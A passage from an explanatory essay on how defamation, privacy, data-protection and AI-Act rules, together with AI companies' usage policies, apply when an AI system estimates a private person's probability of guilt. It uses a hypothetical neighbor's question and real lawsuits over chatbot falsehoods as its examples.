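These rules resemble the philosophers' demand for evidence about the individual. The 1% base rate for contacts of fraudsters describes what other people did, so it would not count as grounds for suspecting Vell. Her number in Orrin's address book mainly shows what he did. The dinner is her own conduct, but it appears innocent. The requirement is not absolute, because the appeal court in *Chase* accepted that strong circumstantial evidence can contribute to reasonable grounds. Courts judge the grounds objectively from what the New Law Journal's *Libel & slander* (2013) calls "primary facts", so an assistant's confidence in its own estimate would not help the company.

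A percentage doesn't fit neatly into the three levels, but judges apply them flexibly. The High Court's *TJM v Chief Constable* (2022) describes the levels as points on a continuum, and *Brown v Bower and Another* (2017) calls them a helpful shorthand and "not a straitjacket". In the Court of Appeal's *Charman v Orion* (2007), a case about the book *Bent Coppers*, the trial judge had placed the book's meaning slightly above level 2. A court might well place "70% likely to be guilty" there too. Even 9% could amount to level 3 if readers took it to mean that she ought to be investigated. But English courts ask what an ordinary reader would understand from the whole text, so 9% probably would not amount to level 3 if the answer also explained that ten of every eleven such contacts are innocent.

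The burden of proof can decide such a case. In England the defendant must prove that a damaging statement is true, whereas in the United States the claimant must prove that it is false if it concerns a public matter and the defendant is a media organization. Suppose an assistant calls Vell guilty, and the evidence at trial leaves exactly a 50% chance that she is. In an American court she would fail to prove the statement false, but in an English court the company would fail to prove it true.

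English law also protects honest opinions if the statement indicates what they are based on and an honest person could have held them on the facts that existed. This defense is easier to use when an assistant shows its prior and likelihood ratio than when it gives only a number. But the defense fails if the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and it is unclear who holds an opinion that a chatbot generated. Claimants must also show serious harm to their reputation, which may be difficult if only one neighbor read the answer.

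The neighbor also takes a legal risk if he posts the assistant's answer. English law generally treats people who repeat an accusation as if they had made it themselves, so proving that the assistant wrote "70%" would not be a defense.

### The cases against AI companies

OpenAI won the first major American ruling, in a lawsuit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a different lawsuit, and it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he had established that it had invented the accusation.

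In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI on three grounds. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters, because ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI had published general disclaimers. Walters also failed to show negligence or actual malice, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but he notes that such lawsuits have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat them.

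Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The comparison fits a probability of guilt better than it fit his own case. Riehl learned the truth by looking at the lawsuit, but Vell's neighbor has no document he can check to find out whether she is guilty.

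Courts have let two later claims proceed past the first stage. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI made about him between August and October 2025. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that they are true. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). She stressed that a claimant has to show very little at this stage, since Delaware asks only whether success is possible. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot he called a habitual liar, but she accepted for now the chatbot's figure that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 users.

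The ruling doesn't settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. Adams also postponed deciding what effect Google's disclaimers have until the court has evidence of what users saw. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) adds that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it.

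The warnings Starbuck had sent to Google mattered more. As a public figure, he must prove actual malice by the people responsible for the statements, but nobody at Google reads each answer before a user does. Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements, so he can argue that employees knew of the problem and let it continue. Vell can't send such a letter about an answer she has never heard of. As a private person, she could instead try to prove negligence, perhaps by arguing that a reasonable company would have tested whether its estimates of guilt were calibrated.

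The second case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. James Keene, a former FBI informant whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois allowed most of his claim to proceed on September 14, 2026. The judge distinguished the case from *Walters* because someone who searches Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts, while Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had seen many signs that it might be wrong. Google's link to an accurate Wikipedia page wasn't enough to defeat the claim, since many users would see no reason to check it. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint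 on October 14, alleging that the false statements continued into late September. He has yet to prove his allegations.

The Regional Court of Munich went further in 2026, though only in a temporary injunction, when it barred Google from spreading false claims that tied two publishers to scams. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own content because it drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that the false summary appeared when users followed Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" to a company's name. The suspicion therefore came from the suggested search, much as it comes from the question when a neighbor asks why Vell helped Orrin.

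Section 230, an American law, usually protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, but it may not protect these companies. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law doesn't cover content that an AI generates. If an assistant turned ten users' rumors about Vell into "70%", it would have produced something that none of those users wrote.

All these cases concern invented facts, whereas an estimate of guilt may rest entirely on true ones. The Munich ruling is the closest, because inventing a link between a company and a scam resembles inferring one between a bookkeeper and a fraud. The judge in Keene's case quoted an older rule that may help careful assistants, which protects a speaker who is plainly offering a subjective view, such as a conjecture, and isn't claiming to possess verifiable facts. "Starting from a guess of 1%, I get about 9%" is plainly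 a conjecture, but "70%" at the top of a page of search results may not be plain enough to qualify.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The act's preamble lists nationality, debts, number of children and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

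The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* paraphrases the ban for customers but omits this exception, which is the part closest to a question about past guilt.

If detectives have false invoices in Vell's handwriting and use an AI system to help them compare the documents, that use fits the exception well. It doesn't fit if they have only her job, her debts and her acquaintance with Orrin. The dinner falls somewhere in between, because anyone can verify that it took place, but whether it was linked to the fraud is disputed.

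A neighbor's question probably falls outside the ban. The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, describe these risk assessments as generally predicting future crimes. They also apply the ban mainly to police forces and to private organizations that act for them or must by law assess the risk of crime, such as banks checking for money laundering. "Did Vell help Orrin?" is about the past, and the neighbor has no official role. If he asked whether she would commit fraud next year, his question would be closer to what the law describes, but he still would not be working for the police.

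### Data protection and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about an identifiable person's past or future, including opinions and assessments, so "Vell: 70%" is personal data. A neighbor who asks for purely personal reasons is exempt, but the company that runs the assistant is not.

The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase mistakes. They may process data about criminal convictions and offenses only under the control of an official authority or where the law specifically permits it, with safeguards for the people concerned. British law, which has kept the GDPR's main rules, expressly extends this restriction to alleged offenses. Read strictly, the restriction could forbid an AI company from generating any estimate of a private person's guilt, high or low, though countries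 must also make exceptions for journalism and free expression.

A complaint in Norway relies on the duty of accuracy. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real hometown and the correct number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. It also argued that a disclaimer does not excuse inaccurate data.

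It is easy to identify what was inaccurate in Holmen's answer because courts keep records of convictions, but it is harder to say whether a 9% estimate for Vell is inaccurate. The ICO, the British regulator that investigated London's gangs list, advises organizations to record such outputs as statistically informed guesses rather than facts. Vell could still demand that the company correct the information behind the estimate, for example by adding that the dinner was a sailing-club event. She also has a right to ask what data the company holds about her, but an assistant may recalculate the figure each time somebody asks, and the only copy may be in her neighbor's chat history.

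### When a true suspicion is private

English law can protect suspects even against true reports. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered an article by the news agency Bloomberg about a businessman under criminal investigation. The article was based on a confidential letter that a British law enforcement body had sent to another country. The court held that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. The businessman kept the £25,000 in damages that a lower court had awarded him.

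He did not have to prove that anything in the article was false, because he was suing for misuse of private information. The judges reasoned that publicity about an investigation usually damages a suspect's reputation despite the presumption of innocence. Their reasoning fits the experiments in which hints of bribery harmed a politician even after a denial. A court must still weigh privacy against freedom of expression, so publication may be lawful if the public interest is strong enough.

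If an assistant found a leaked police letter about Vell and used it to raise her probability of guilt from 9% to 30%, the estimate might be well founded and still reveal something private. Citing the letter would make the reasoning easier to check but the intrusion worse. The ruling concerned investigations by the state, so it would not stop an assistant from discussing a rumor among neighbors, and it offers less protection once the information is widely known.

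### What AI companies forbid their users to do

AI companies publish rules for users that partly copy these laws. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, forbid predicting or assessing a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This ban closely follows the AI Act but applies to users everywhere. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list the ban among the changes, which mostly clarified existing rules, such as those on law enforcement and high-stakes decisions.

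Another OpenAI rule may matter more to Vell. It prohibits evaluating or classifying people based on their social behavior or personal traits, and it doesn't contain the word "solely" or refer to future crimes. Having dinner with Orrin is social behavior, so the rule could cover an estimate of her guilt. But OpenAI's examples are social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes, which suggest that the rule is aimed at systems that sort many people, not at a single question in a chat. OpenAI also forbids defamation, and that rule would cover a user's request for help writing a false post about her.

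Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses on official decisions and bars users from having Claude make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including whether to investigate, charge or arrest somebody. This is stricter than the balance of harms alone would require, since a quiet investigation is one of the few steps that a probability as low as 9% might justify. But police can search homes and detain people, and the experience with Chicago's list suggests that they may treat a score as a reason to suspect someone.

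Two of Anthropic's other rules are more relevant to the neighbor's question. One forbids spreading "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". That would apply to a user who wanted a thread linking Vell to Orrin through photographs and club memberships, but probably not to one who sincerely asked whether the rumor was true. The other forbids scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behavior without notifying them or getting their consent. An estimate that Vell is 9% likely to be a fraudster could count as such a score, and nobody has notified Vell.

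Anthropic exempts journalism from these surveillance and criminal justice rules, as long as it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. A reporter could therefore be freer than a neighbor to ask the same question about Vell. Google's December 2024 policy also emphasized systems and decisions. It barred tracking people without their consent, and making harmful automated decisions about them in areas such as employment and law without human supervision.

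| Request about Vell | AI Act's ban on crime prediction | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police ask whether she will commit fraud, using only her traits | Banned | Banned | Banned if it suggests a police decision |
| Police ask whether to investigate her for the false invoices | May fall under the exception if facts link her to the crime | Needs OpenAI's approval | Banned |
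| Her employer asks whether to dismiss her over them | Probably outside the ban | A human must review an automated decision | A qualified person must review the advice, and she must learn that AI was used |
| A neighbor asks how likely it is that she helped Orrin | Probably outside the ban | Unclear; the rule on social behavior might apply | Unclear; the rule on scoring people might apply |

This debate is mostly about the last request, and the rules are least clear on it. They also cover only what users may do. Companies guide the assistant's answers through documents such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution. The constitution's honesty norms permit Claude to decline to answer but not to be deliberately vague.

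The employer's request is the only one in the table for which a rule clearly entitles Vell to be told that an AI system was involved. Anthropic requires this disclosure when its products contribute to decisions about dismissing a worker or ending a tenancy, so her landlord would have the same duty. Once told, she could ask what the assistant had based its answer on and explain that the dinner was the sailing club's. A neighbor who posts the figure online could also cause her to lose the same job, but would not have to tell her anything.
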